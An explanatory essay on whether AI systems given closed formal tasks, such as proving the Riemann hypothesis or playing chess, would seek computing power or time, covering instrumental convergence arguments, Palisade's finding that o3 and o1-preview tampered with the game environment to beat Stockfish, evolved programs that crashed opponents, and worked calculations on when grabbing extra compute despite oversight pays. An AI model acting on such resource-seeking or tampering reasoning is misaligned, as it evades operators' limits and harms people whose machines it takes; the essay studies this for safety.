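# Closed formal tasks and the open world: why sealing the problem does not seal the machine that solves it

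## The argument that a harmless mathematical task can lead to a search for resources

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Someone asks a very capable machine to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, with implications for how often prime numbers occur. The machine works out that more computing power would help, so it converts the Earth, or in some versions the solar system, into computers, killing humanity as a side effect.

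The story is worth studying because of the task it uses. Most worries about AI concern machines with a job in the world, such as running a factory or fighting a war. A theorem involves no people, land or money, and a proof of it is right or wrong whatever happens outside. The argument that a machine kept to such work can still do harm is decades old, and it now applies to systems that exist. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026.

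A formal task is one whose success is defined entirely by mathematics or rules, such as proving a theorem or winning at chess. The solver is any system that searches for a solution. It runs on a host machine, the physical computers, memory, power and network that support it. Its resources are the things outside the problem that it needs to succeed, chiefly computing power and time. The evaluator is the person or program that decides whether the solver succeeded. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal, the way most people want money. In the thought experiment, the proof is the final goal and the computers are an instrumental one.

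### Who told the story

Most retellings credit the argument to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but the evidence for this is weaker than its repetition suggests. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote one sentence about it in the 2003 edition of their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, saying that Minsky "once suggested" that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger supercomputers. Later writers rely on that sentence. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) states only that Minsky "is said to have created" the scenario, and replaces the Earth with the solar system.

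The most direct testimony about Minsky's argument comes from Drexler (2015), who recalled in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky observed that an infant takes on something as large as learning to talk in order to get a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. Drexler wrote this down some twenty-five years later, but it is a first-hand memory and contains the whole argument. Minsky had published a similar idea earlier. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, quotes a 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, where Minsky placed the "ultimate risk" in goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful. He warned that a small, careless design mistake could then put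 the programs' goals ahead of ours, though he did not use the example of proving a theorem. Minsky was not very worried about such scenarios because he expected people to test an AI extensively before deploying it.

Minsky was not alone in having this idea. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an admittedly incomplete timeline of early arguments up to 1993, traces resource-seeking as a machine's subgoal to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, about a program that spreads from computer to computer. The timeline has no entry for the Riemann hypothesis.

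The scenario appears under its present name in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a design document by Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky classed it as a "subgoal stomp", a failure in which a means displaces the end it was meant to serve, and described this as one of the failures people asked about most. The document does not mention Minsky, so the Riemann version may well have been in circulation already. The surviving record does not show who first formulated it.

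The passage is mostly reassuring, unlike the later warnings Yudkowsky is known for. It describes two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, the machine seeks the proof on behalf of the person who asked, but doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that dismantling the solar system would be bad for that person. Yudkowsky thought crude checks would catch this, since the amount of mass an action affects is enough to show that it needs a closer look. He also thought a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to see the problem. In the second, the designers make the proof the machine's top-level goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky called that sheer recklessness because it leaves out the context of the request, which is that somebody has to be there to hear the answer and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people.

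Nick Bostrom discussed the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) and was far less reassured. John Danaher's commentary on the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that Bostrom calls it "infrastructure profusion", meaning that a machine with a modest goal builds a vast apparatus to serve it. In this case, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computation. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the same chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, list the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe beside the better-known machine that turns everything into paperclips.

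Bostrom also argued that making the goal smaller does not obviously help. If a machine that reasons by probabilities is asked for just a million paperclips, it will never be completely certain that it has made them. It can always raise the probability a little by making more, or by building a bigger computer to check for obscure mistakes. Asking it to stop at 95% certainty is no guarantee either, because it may not get there in a way that humans would consider sensible. Danaher admitted to not knowing what to make of these arguments.

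On Bostrom's reasoning, a machine that has proved a theorem could still use more resources to make sure that the proof is correct. This holds even though a proof looks like a perfect example of what Yudkowsky in 2001 called a "once-off" goal, one that no later event can undo. He observed that once a machine has met such a goal, the goal gives it no further reason to keep existing.

### From one theorem to most goals

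Steve Omohundro made a general version of the argument, which does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis or chess, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He opened by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answered that the robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. In the text of the accompanying talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to steal resources. He later reduced the part about resources to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more resources.

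Omohundro argued on economic grounds in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible. A system that maximises expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, will therefore develop subgoals about resources. Omohundro called these subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, which is an important qualification.

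In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the claim to agents of all kinds. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants, so a superintelligent machine might care about nothing except calculating decimals of pi. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that extra computers would be useful.

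Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for people with all sorts of aims, but nobody feels a drive to do it. This distinction partly answers an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 12*. Pinker complained that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. But the Riemann machine could seek computers without any desire to dominate, simply because they would help it reach its goal.

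The scope of the general thesis is still disputed. *Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, tests it with decision theory by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires, but no reason to give better than even odds to choices that promote acquiring resources. One reply is that Gallow's models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources for later use. This dispute matters less for formal tasks, because a solver's objective is not chosen at random. The relevant question is whether computing power, time or a favourable verdict would help with the particular task. Yudkowsky had already warned that a subgoal can be common across goal systems in general without being present in any specific one.

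### The four premises

The Riemann story runs several assumptions together. Pulled apart, they come to four.

- *Dependence.* The solver's success depends on physical things, namely computing power, time and the evaluator's verdict.
- *Reach.* Some outputs of the solver can change those things.
- *Selection.* The solver, or the training that shaped it, favours outputs by their effect on success, whatever the path by which they have that effect.
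- *Advantage.* Changing those things raises the chance of success more than further work on the problem does, and nothing in the objective counts against it.

If all four are true, the solver will tend to choose outputs that change its computing power, its time or its evaluator's verdict over outputs that only advance the proof or the game. An output here is anything that leaves the solver, such as a line of proof, a chess move, a command to the host machine or a message to a person.

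A solver's actions can be selected for their results through planning or through training. Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind an agent that plans by comparing the likely results of its options and taking the best. Training can produce the same tendency to seek resources without any planning. If runs that obtain extra processor time succeed more often, a training procedure that strengthens whatever came before success will make the solver more likely to seek processor time, even if nothing inside the solver represents why this helps.

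A solver that obtains one extra hour on a shared server fits the listed premises, which mention neither planets nor superintelligence. The thought experiment reaches a larger scale by assuming an extreme degree of Reach, in the form of a machine that can take a solar system apart. It also assumes the last clause of Advantage by giving the machine no goal except the proof. Yudkowsky saw why this second assumption matters: the gain from converting the whole solar system might be extremely small, but the machine would still prefer to convert it if its goal system gave no weight to what would be lost.

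### Taking the premises away

An invented example shows why the argument needs all four conditions. A solver has one hour to find a proof. Its chance of success is 30% if it keeps working, and 45% if it first sends a command that brings a second computer into use. The command is available, the solver ranks outputs by chance of success, and its objective does not mention computers, so it sends the command.

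Dependence fails if the task is noughts and crosses instead of a proof, and the solver already stores the best reply to every position. A second computer would add nothing, so the solver has no reason to obtain one. The corresponding remedy is to choose tasks that the solver can comfortably finish with what it already has, and to make success depend on as little else as possible.

Now suppose the theorem is still hard but the solver lacks Reach. The second computer would still raise the chance to 45%, but the solver can output only lines of proof, which cannot switch on a computer. The remedy in this case is how engineers connect the solver to the world. Drexler sketched systems of this kind in 2015. They compute with assigned resources and finish by delivering an answer, through fixed interfaces that carry only domain-specific content such as mathematical expressions. Their operators can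 also restart them from a saved state, so nothing carries over from one task to the next.

Without Selection, the command may be available and useful, but its usefulness may not make the solver any more likely to use it. A solver that always writes whatever a human mathematician would most probably write next might still ask for a second computer, if mathematicians often do, but it would be copying a habit, and the 45% would not affect its choice. This suggests changing how developers train the solver or how it picks its outputs, for instance by rewarding each step for its quality as mathematics, regardless of whether the whole attempt succeeded.

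Advantage can fail in two ways. If bringing in the second computer uses up fifty minutes of the hour, the chance of success might drop to 20%, and the solver does better to get on with the proof. Grace argues more generally in *Superintelligence 12* that short time horizons and easily fulfilled goals make investment in infrastructure less valuable than direct work on the problem. The objective can also penalize the solver for using a computer nobody gave it. If the penalty is equivalent to twenty percentage points, 45 becomes 25, which is less than the 30 it would have without the computer. Deadlines, easier targets and penalties are all remedies that target Advantage, as is restoring the context that Yudkowsky said gets lost when a designer turns a request into a supreme goal. Bostrom's doubts about limited goals apply to this group of remedies.

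The premises are not strictly independent. Changing the host machine can raise the chance of success only if success depends on the host machine and some output can change it, so Advantage presupposes Dependence and Reach. Listing them separately is still useful because each can fail in a different place: the task, the connections between solver and world, the training, or the objective. The premises can also hold for one physical thing and fail for another. Engineers may fix a solver's hardware and deadline so firmly that no output affects either, but its answer must still reach the evaluator, and success also depends on the evaluator's verdict.

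## What a formal domain closes and what it leaves open

When people call mathematics and chess closed domains, "closed" can mean at least four things, and a task that is closed in one sense may be open in the others. A machine working inside such a domain may therefore still be able to affect things outside it.

### Four meanings of "closed"

- *Closed success condition.* Only formal objects count. A proof follows from the axioms or it doesn't, and the state of the solver's computer has no bearing on which.
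- *Closed outputs.* The solver can produce only candidate solutions, such as chess moves or lines of proof.
- *Closed knowledge.* Nothing in the solver represents the world outside the problem, including the computer it runs on.
- *Closed host.* Nothing the solver does can alter the host machine or anything connected to it.

A formal task has a closed success condition by definition. This doesn't determine the other three, because they depend on the solver and how engineers have installed it. Suppose the task is to prove a theorem, and the solver succeeds if a proof checker accepts its proof. A proof checker is a program, such as the core of the language Lean, that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. One solver might be a small program that tries combinations of proof steps on a computer with no network connection. Another might be an AI agent that can install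 software, rent servers and send email. Both must prove the same theorem to the same checker, so the success condition cannot be what makes the small program harmless.

Closed outputs and a closed host both weaken Reach, the premise that some outputs can change the things success depends on. Closed knowledge weakens one form of Selection, since a solver cannot plan to use something it has no representation of, but a closed success condition weakens neither premise.

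The output of a closed formal task can still affect the computer that checks it. A proof in Lean is a formal object, but it is also a file of computer code, which can do other things when a computer processes it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people who verified it checked an inert export of the proof. Although the original files were nominally just a candidate solution, the verifiers wanted to avoid any malicious code they might contain.

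No host is strictly closed, because every computation uses power, heats a chip, fills memory and takes time. These effects matter to the argument only if they differ between outputs and the difference changes the solver's chance of success. If a chess program heats its processor equally whichever move it plays, the heat is no basis for choosing one move over another.

### Answer search and action search

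A conventional chess engine is a fixed program that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Suppose the same computer is also running a backup program, and closing it would let the engine look one move further ahead. The tree contains only chess moves, so the engine never considers closing the backup program. More time would not change this, because the engine would only examine more chess positions.

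This is answer search, in which the candidates are only possible solutions, such as proof steps or chess moves. In action search, the candidates include actions on a computer or on people, such as running commands or sending messages. The difference doesn't depend on how clever the search is, because the same tree-search method could be used on chess moves or on operating system commands. It could come across the backup program only when searching commands.

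Some of the best current theorem provers do action search. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, tools for working with Lean. The agent could run code, try several proof steps side by side, search libraries of known theorems and consult other language models when it got stuck. It solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the median human score was 2 out of 120. The problems did not dictate the agent's internet access or its budget. Liu and colleagues switched off internet search so that the agent could not look up solutions, and set the budget at roughly $50 for most problems and $1,000 for the one that gave it the most trouble.

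The agent could even change the problem, whereas an answer search has to take the question as given. In a larger project with human mathematicians, the agent sometimes worked out that a statement it was trying to prove was false, and rewrote the statement. Liu and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one for a mathematician who has made a mistake.

Research mathematics can consist mostly of operating a computer, even when the goal is purely formal. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function after a staff member who was not a mathematician asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On the second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs, partly to test ideas numerically against known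 zeros of the function.

A general language model can also work inside an answer search. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that directs the model through a set routine. It prompts the model for an informal proof, has the model translate this into Lean, and runs the checker. If the proof fails, the program prompts the model to break the theorem into smaller results. It stores whatever the checker has accepted so that other attempts can reuse it. The program controls what happens to the model's arguments, Lean code and suggestions for what to prove next.

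LEAP also solved all twelve Putnam problems, with less total running time than Liu and colleagues reported for their agent. So free use of a command line seems unnecessary for problems of this kind. Twelve problems is a small sample, though, and competition questions come with exact statements and known answers. The zeta result relied on numerical experiments that a solver restricted to lines of proof could not have run.

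Chess offers the same contrast within a single game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software environment in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of its 123 runs. Stockfish and the language models had the same definition of winning, but Stockfish searched over moves, while the models could also act on the computer.

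The set-up made the Advantage premise unusually easy to satisfy. The o3 model never won a game normally, so it had almost nothing to gain from further effort at chess. Ward notes that the tampering rates all come from one task, that judges disagreed about as many as a quarter of the runs, and that two models which had left the game alone began to tamper with it when a reworded prompt emphasised the opponent's strength. Two other models made no attempt, but their runs often failed for technical reasons, so it is hard to say whether they declined to tamper or never reached the point of choosing. The study is good evidence that a language model playing chess can step outside the game, but poor evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

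### A player that manages its own memory

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder case that falls between the fixed engine and the agent. Its official outputs are moves, but its neural network also guides which branches of the tree the search explores, which can affect how much memory the search uses. Writers on AI safety have disagreed about whether a player like this could learn to interfere with other programs on its computer.

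The sceptics began from Omohundro's chess robot. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, and the sceptics knew of none that had shut down other programs to free up memory. They thought a theory that fails to explain this is not much use. Their own explanation was that a search through chess positions will never find such an action because the search space does not contain it.

The reply described how it might happen anyway. Memory limits how much of the tree a search can hold. If the programmer forgets to cap the search's memory use, or sets the cap wrongly for the machine, the search can fill the memory. The operating system then closes a program to free some up, and that program may belong to someone else. With more memory, the search looks further ahead and judges positions more accurately. If training strengthens whatever pattern of exploration came before good results, the network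 may learn to explore very widely at the start of a game, wait for the extra memory, and then use it. It would do this without ever representing the other programs.

The person who told this story conceded that in AlphaZero itself, the benefit might be too faint for the network to learn from, and that a version in which the network directly controls the growth of the tree would be a better candidate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exploring widely at the start wastes effort and lowers the player's win rate by one percentage point, while extra memory raises it by five points in the games where the player gets it. The habit then helps only if the player gets the extra memory in more than one game in five. If that happens in three games out of ten, the net gain is half a point. Distinguishing that gain from luck would take roughly 80,000 games with the habit and another 80,000 without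 it. Large training runs include millions of games, so that is no barrier in itself. But if the player trains against a copy of itself on the same machine, the copy may get the freed memory too, which would cancel the advantage.

The sceptics answered that the story depends entirely on how one program and one operating system happen to handle memory. A theorem about goal-directed agents would not help a programmer who had never thought about those details, and a programmer who had could just cap the memory. This seems right as engineering advice, and a later section discusses such caps. But it doesn't show that the story is impossible, and in a way it accepts the story's main point. A player that influences its own memory use has a second output besides its moves, and training can select on that output too. Whether this has any effect depends on the host machine, which the rules of chess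 don't cover.

Defenders of the story also said that the lack of real examples proves little, since perhaps nobody has trained such a system for long enough. That argument applies to learned players, for which the case remains hypothetical, but not to fixed engines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have acquired the habit however long it ran, because nothing about its use of memory changed its program.

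### Success without knowledge of the machine

The network in that story learns to exploit a computer without representing that it runs on one. Whether a system can do this depends on what selects its behavior. A planner has to predict the results of its options, so it needs some representation of anything it plans to use. The invented solver described earlier has a 30% chance of finding a proof, which rises to 45% if it first sends a command for a second computer. A planner with no representation of computers would predict 30% either way, so it would have no reason to send the command.

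Trial and error does not require this. Suppose the solver sends the command by accident in 100 runs out of 1,000. About 45 of those runs succeed, along with about 270 of the other 900. If its developers then train it to imitate its successful runs, 45 of the 315 examples, or 14%, contain the command, up from 10% of the original runs. Because runs with the command succeed 45% of the time and the others 30%, the ratio of runs with the command to runs without it grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After six rounds, 56% of runs send the command, even if the developers never noticed it.

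The same arithmetic shows how the process can fail. If the solver never sends the command, training has nothing to strengthen, because zero multiplied by 1.5 is still zero. Rewarding good mathematics instead of success may also lower the factor to 1 or less.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin whose final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. Most students submitted ordinary search programs. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random variations on a population of networks and keeps those that win. The network received the state of the board and returned the coordinates of its next move, in a format that allowed extremely large numbers.

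The algorithm came to favour networks that opened with a move extremely far from the rest of the play, because those networks often won. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

This player's success condition, outputs and knowledge were all closed. Only the result of the game counted, it could only name squares, and it took in nothing except the board. It still crashed other people's programs, because they allocated memory in response to its moves. The fixed chess engine would not have found this way to win, because its scores come from chess positions. The evolutionary algorithm scored its networks by what happened when the programs ran, and an opponent's crash counted as a win.

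The player gained no resources for itself, so the case shows a side effect on computers and falls short of the resource-seeking in Omohundro's argument. It is also an anecdote, one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose for being surprising from about 90 submitted by researchers who witnessed the events. A collection chosen this way can show that something happens, but not how often.

In another case, the evolved system was a physical circuit with no software of its own. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to do without one, so he gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, and the algorithm tested each candidate wiring in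 real hardware. Candidates scored higher the steadier their signal was and the closer it was to the target frequency. Because randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate, Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was pure noise, to give the algorithm a starting point.

Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the metal tracks of the circuit board acting as an aerial. Each measurement lasted two thousandths of a second, and the signal was steady enough over that time to score well. Some other circuits oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and others worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that was measuring them.

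Evolving an oscillator is not a formal task, because success depends on a physical signal. The radio is still relevant to closed knowledge, because its ten transistors contained no knowledge, yet selection produced a circuit that made use of the room it was in. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in unconstrained hardware can exploit any physical property that affects the circuit's behavior.

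Bird and Layzell qualified their claim with the word "unconstrained," which limits how widely the lesson applies. Layzell's components had no fixed function and responded to many kinds of influence. Ordinary digital chips switch their transistors fully on or off, which keeps most stray physical effects from reaching the programs running on them. Bird and Layzell also argued that a simulation could practically never have produced the radio, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the experimenter thought to include. A proof search on a normal computer is more like the simulation than the board of transistors, so any way out is more likely to be through software, as it was in the Austin tournament.

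### Keeping the solver ignorant

If planning needs knowledge, designers could try to keep that knowledge out of the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such approach, STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which help reveal what a network is computing, to check that it was not modeling anything else. The main advantage is that the model would not have to represent people. Without a detailed picture of how humans behave, it would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it.

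Hubinger did not think this was enough, because the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would probably still have instrumental goals that put it at odds with humans. The hope is that a real one never reaches that point because it never reasons about anything beyond its problems. But it might build other models while solving them, and those might reason about the outside world. Hubinger therefore suggested also preventing the model from developing any internal optimisation of its own, or making that optimisation myopic, so that it optimises only for the current step.

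The proposal also has drawbacks. A model confined to technical problems could be very valuable for something like protein folding, but it would be useless for much of what people want from AI. It could not help make later AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about humans or what they want. Hubinger worried that it might speed up the development of powerful technology, including more powerful AI, without making any of it safer.

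STEM AI closes off less than it may appear to. Engineering includes computers, and a model that can design a processor can represent the fact that calculations run on processors. Leaving people out of the training data makes it harder for the model to plan to influence a human evaluator, but does much less to stop it from planning to get more computing power.

Restricting the training to pure mathematics is stricter. People who favour this point out that nobody can deduce from the axioms of arithmetic that a physical world exists, let alone a server in it. They suggest training with no human data, as some game-playing programs have learned from the rules alone. If the system has to see computer code, developers could strip out the variable names and anything else that hints at where the code came from. Even a system with superhuman mathematical ability might then lack the clues needed to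 plan an escape from its computer.

Critics reply that developers do not work under such clean conditions. Developers log in to the machine to debug the system and measure what it is doing. They also want proofs that a person can understand, which carry far more information than a yes or no. Nobody knows how to make a computer secure against skilled human attackers, so a very capable system running on the machine might need to know little about the wider world to take control of it. These are good reasons to doubt that ignorance of the world would contain a system of unlimited ability. They are weaker objections to the more modest claim, made by some defenders, that a mathematics-only system would be safer than a general one with the same mathematical skill.

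In practice, the strongest provers have not developed this way. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, a general language model. Kung and colleagues found that a general model working through LEAP proved 70% of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, compared with 48% for Aristotle, a system with dedicated proving components, and 5% for specialised proving models.

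*MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark that includes proving theorems in Lean, provides some evidence on the other side. It found that large general models such as GPT-5.4 achieved only modest accuracy, while the best specialised prover in its main comparison reached about 22%. This can be reconciled with the results of Kung and colleagues, who also saw general models do badly when they had to write a whole proof in one pass. The model behind LEAP solved none of the Putnam problems that way, even with 128 tries at each, but it did well once it could use feedback from the checker and build a proof in pieces.

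More importantly for the safeguard, the specialised provers in *MathAdv* are also language models, with extra training on proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored about 1% in its base version, 11% after further training, and nearly 17% with a tree search added. These gains don't show that the knowledge it picked up from ordinary text contributes little, because the comparison includes no prover that skipped the language stage and so can't show how well one would do.

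A developer who wanted a solver with closed knowledge would therefore have to give up the starting point these systems share, a model trained on general text, because such a model already contains a good deal of information about processors, deadlines and the people who mark its work. LEAP suggests limiting the model's output instead of its knowledge. Its routine still passes the model's code to a compiler on a real computer, so someone has to make sure the code can do nothing there except state a proof.

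## When more computing power or time is worth seeking

A solver that can run commands or send messages may be able to get more computing power, but doing so isn't always worth the trouble. A solver that is about to finish its proof gains little from a second computer, while one that is getting nowhere may gain a lot and has less to lose if somebody catches it trying.

### A gamble on ten times the budget

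Suppose that every small amount of computing has the same chance of finding a proof, however much searching came before. A solver that does a total amount of computing c then succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−λc), where λ (lambda) is higher for easier problems. Ten units of computing could mean ten computers running for an hour or one computer running for ten hours.

The solver has one unit of computing power or time. It can work with that or first try to get ten units, with a probability q that somebody stops it and it fails. Trying to get more raises its chance of success if (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−10λ)) is greater than 1 − exp(−λ).

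| λ | Success with 1 unit | Success with 10 units | Attempt pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (hard) | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 90% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 85% |
| 1 | 63% | almost 100% | about 37% |
| 5 (easy) | 99.3% | almost 100% | about 0.7% |

On the hard problem, extra computing makes success more than nine times as likely, so seeking it is worth the risk even if someone usually stops the solver. On the easy problem, the solver would succeed 99.3% of the time without it, so even a 1% risk of being stopped is too high. The incentive to seek resources therefore grows with the difficulty of the task, and a later section describes evidence that AI systems misbehave more on hard tasks.

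The pressure also depends on what the solver could lose. In this gamble it can lose only its chance of a proof, which is worth very little when the problem is hard. If instead nobody stops the solver but its objective includes the fixed twenty-point penalty from the earlier example, it does better without the extra computing on the hard problem, where that computing adds only 8.5 points. The same penalty doesn't deter the solver on problems of middling difficulty. If λ is 0.25, ten units raise the chance of success from 22% to 92%, and a solver would accept a much larger penalty than twenty points for that.

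A solver trying to prove a theorem can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. It can therefore use up its own budget first and seek more only if that fails. By then it has no chance of success without more computing, so any attempt to get more that might work is better than none, however high q is. The solver reaches this point in 99% of runs on the hard problem and 0.7% of runs on the easy one. A firm deadline would prevent a late attempt to get more computers, but it would also give the solver a reason to seek more time.

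The model leaves out several things that would weaken the pressure. Extra computing is rarely as productive as the first unit, because the number of possible proofs grows very fast with their length and some steps have to wait for others. The solver may also have better options. Since λ and c affect the result only through their product, a method that is ten times as efficient has the same effect as ten times the computing, and the solver can look for one without the risk of being stopped. It could also ask for a larger budget. Finally, the model assumes Selection, the premise that the solver favours whatever raises its chance of success, and that the solver knows λ and q, which a real solver would have to guess.

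### What a further calculation is worth

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied the related question of when a machine should stop computing and act. Their answer uses the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing.

Suppose a chess program gives one move a 60% chance of winning and another 55%. Further analysis of the second move has a one-in-five chance of showing that its real figure is 75%, and otherwise will show that it is 50%. Without the analysis, the program plays the first move and wins 60% of the time. With it, the program switches moves one time in five, which raises its average chance of winning by three percentage points, to 63%. Analysis that could not change the choice of move would add nothing. The program should do the analysis if the time spent would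 reduce its chances later in the game by one point, but should move at once if it would reduce them by four.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the same idea to language models, explains that the resource a calculation uses is usually time or energy. When no calculation is worth the resources it would use, the system should stop calculating and act.

This theory normally takes the machine as given. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes Russell and Wefald's definition of the best program as the solution to a problem that includes the limits of its hardware. *Learning to select computations* assumes that calculations have no external effects, so thinking changes only what the system believes and how much time it has left. Neither assumption fits an agent that can use a command line. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies Russell and Wefald's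 theory to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, points out that some of these agents' "thinking" is not purely internal, because an agent may have to interact with its environment to make an observation, and a single tool may both return information and carry out actions.

When a solver can change how much computing power it has, it has a third option besides thinking and acting, which is to acquire more. The value of doing so is the expected improvement from all the calculations the extra machines would make possible, minus the cost of obtaining and running them. The amount of computing power the solver should seek therefore depends on that cost.

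In the exponential model, a little more computing raises the chance of success at a rate of λ × exp(−λc) per unit. Suppose the supply is unlimited, but each unit uses resources worth two percentage points of success. The solver should stop when more computing would add less than that. With λ at 5, it should stop after about 1.1 units, and with λ at 0.5, after about 6.4. With λ at 0.01, it should not start, because even the first unit adds only one point. If computing uses nothing of value, there is no stopping point, because each further unit always adds something. Similarly, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, a result that Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces to a 1966 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good.

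A penalty on computing works only if it applies to all the computing the solver uses, wherever it comes from. If the operators penalize use of the assigned machine but cannot measure what the solver uses elsewhere, the penalty gives the solver a reason to prefer machines that nobody assigned to it.

### Taking resources from regions the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents one of the first mathematical versions of Omohundro's argument. Its model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to each region's state at the time it halts, and it always follows a plan that maximizes the total. It is indifferent to a region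 if it values all of that region's states equally.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about their central idea, the "cheap lunch", which is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because it takes energy but the panels later collect more.

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and one of its best plans leaves room for a cheap lunch there, then at least one best plan collects resources from that region. Another best plan may still leave the region alone.
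- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan collects resources from the region.
- The same is true of a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

For example, suppose an agent values a complete proof at 100 and a partial one at 40, and it can finish the proof only with power from the building next door. If the state of that building can change the agent's total value by at most 10, every best plan takes the power, because finishing the proof adds 60. If the building's state can change the total by as much as 80, the third theorem does not determine whether the best plan takes the power, and the answer depends on what taking it would do to the building.

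The theorems show only that the agent takes something. To show how it might take nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which means used up. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently becomes an X, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others together start with at least m zeros, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

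The condition about zeros guarantees that the agent has a use for every unit of energy. The task of proving a theorem might not. If the agent wanted only one particular 0 to become a 1, burning one bit would be enough. Burning the rest would neither help nor hurt by the agent's standards, and the model does not determine which of several equally good plans the agent follows.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to leave humans alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. An agent indifferent to the Earth has no reason to choose between the Earth and the asteroids if it profits from both. It trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking their resources would. Both conclusions follow from the model's strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly how its universe works, stands outside it, and finds the best plan without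 effort.

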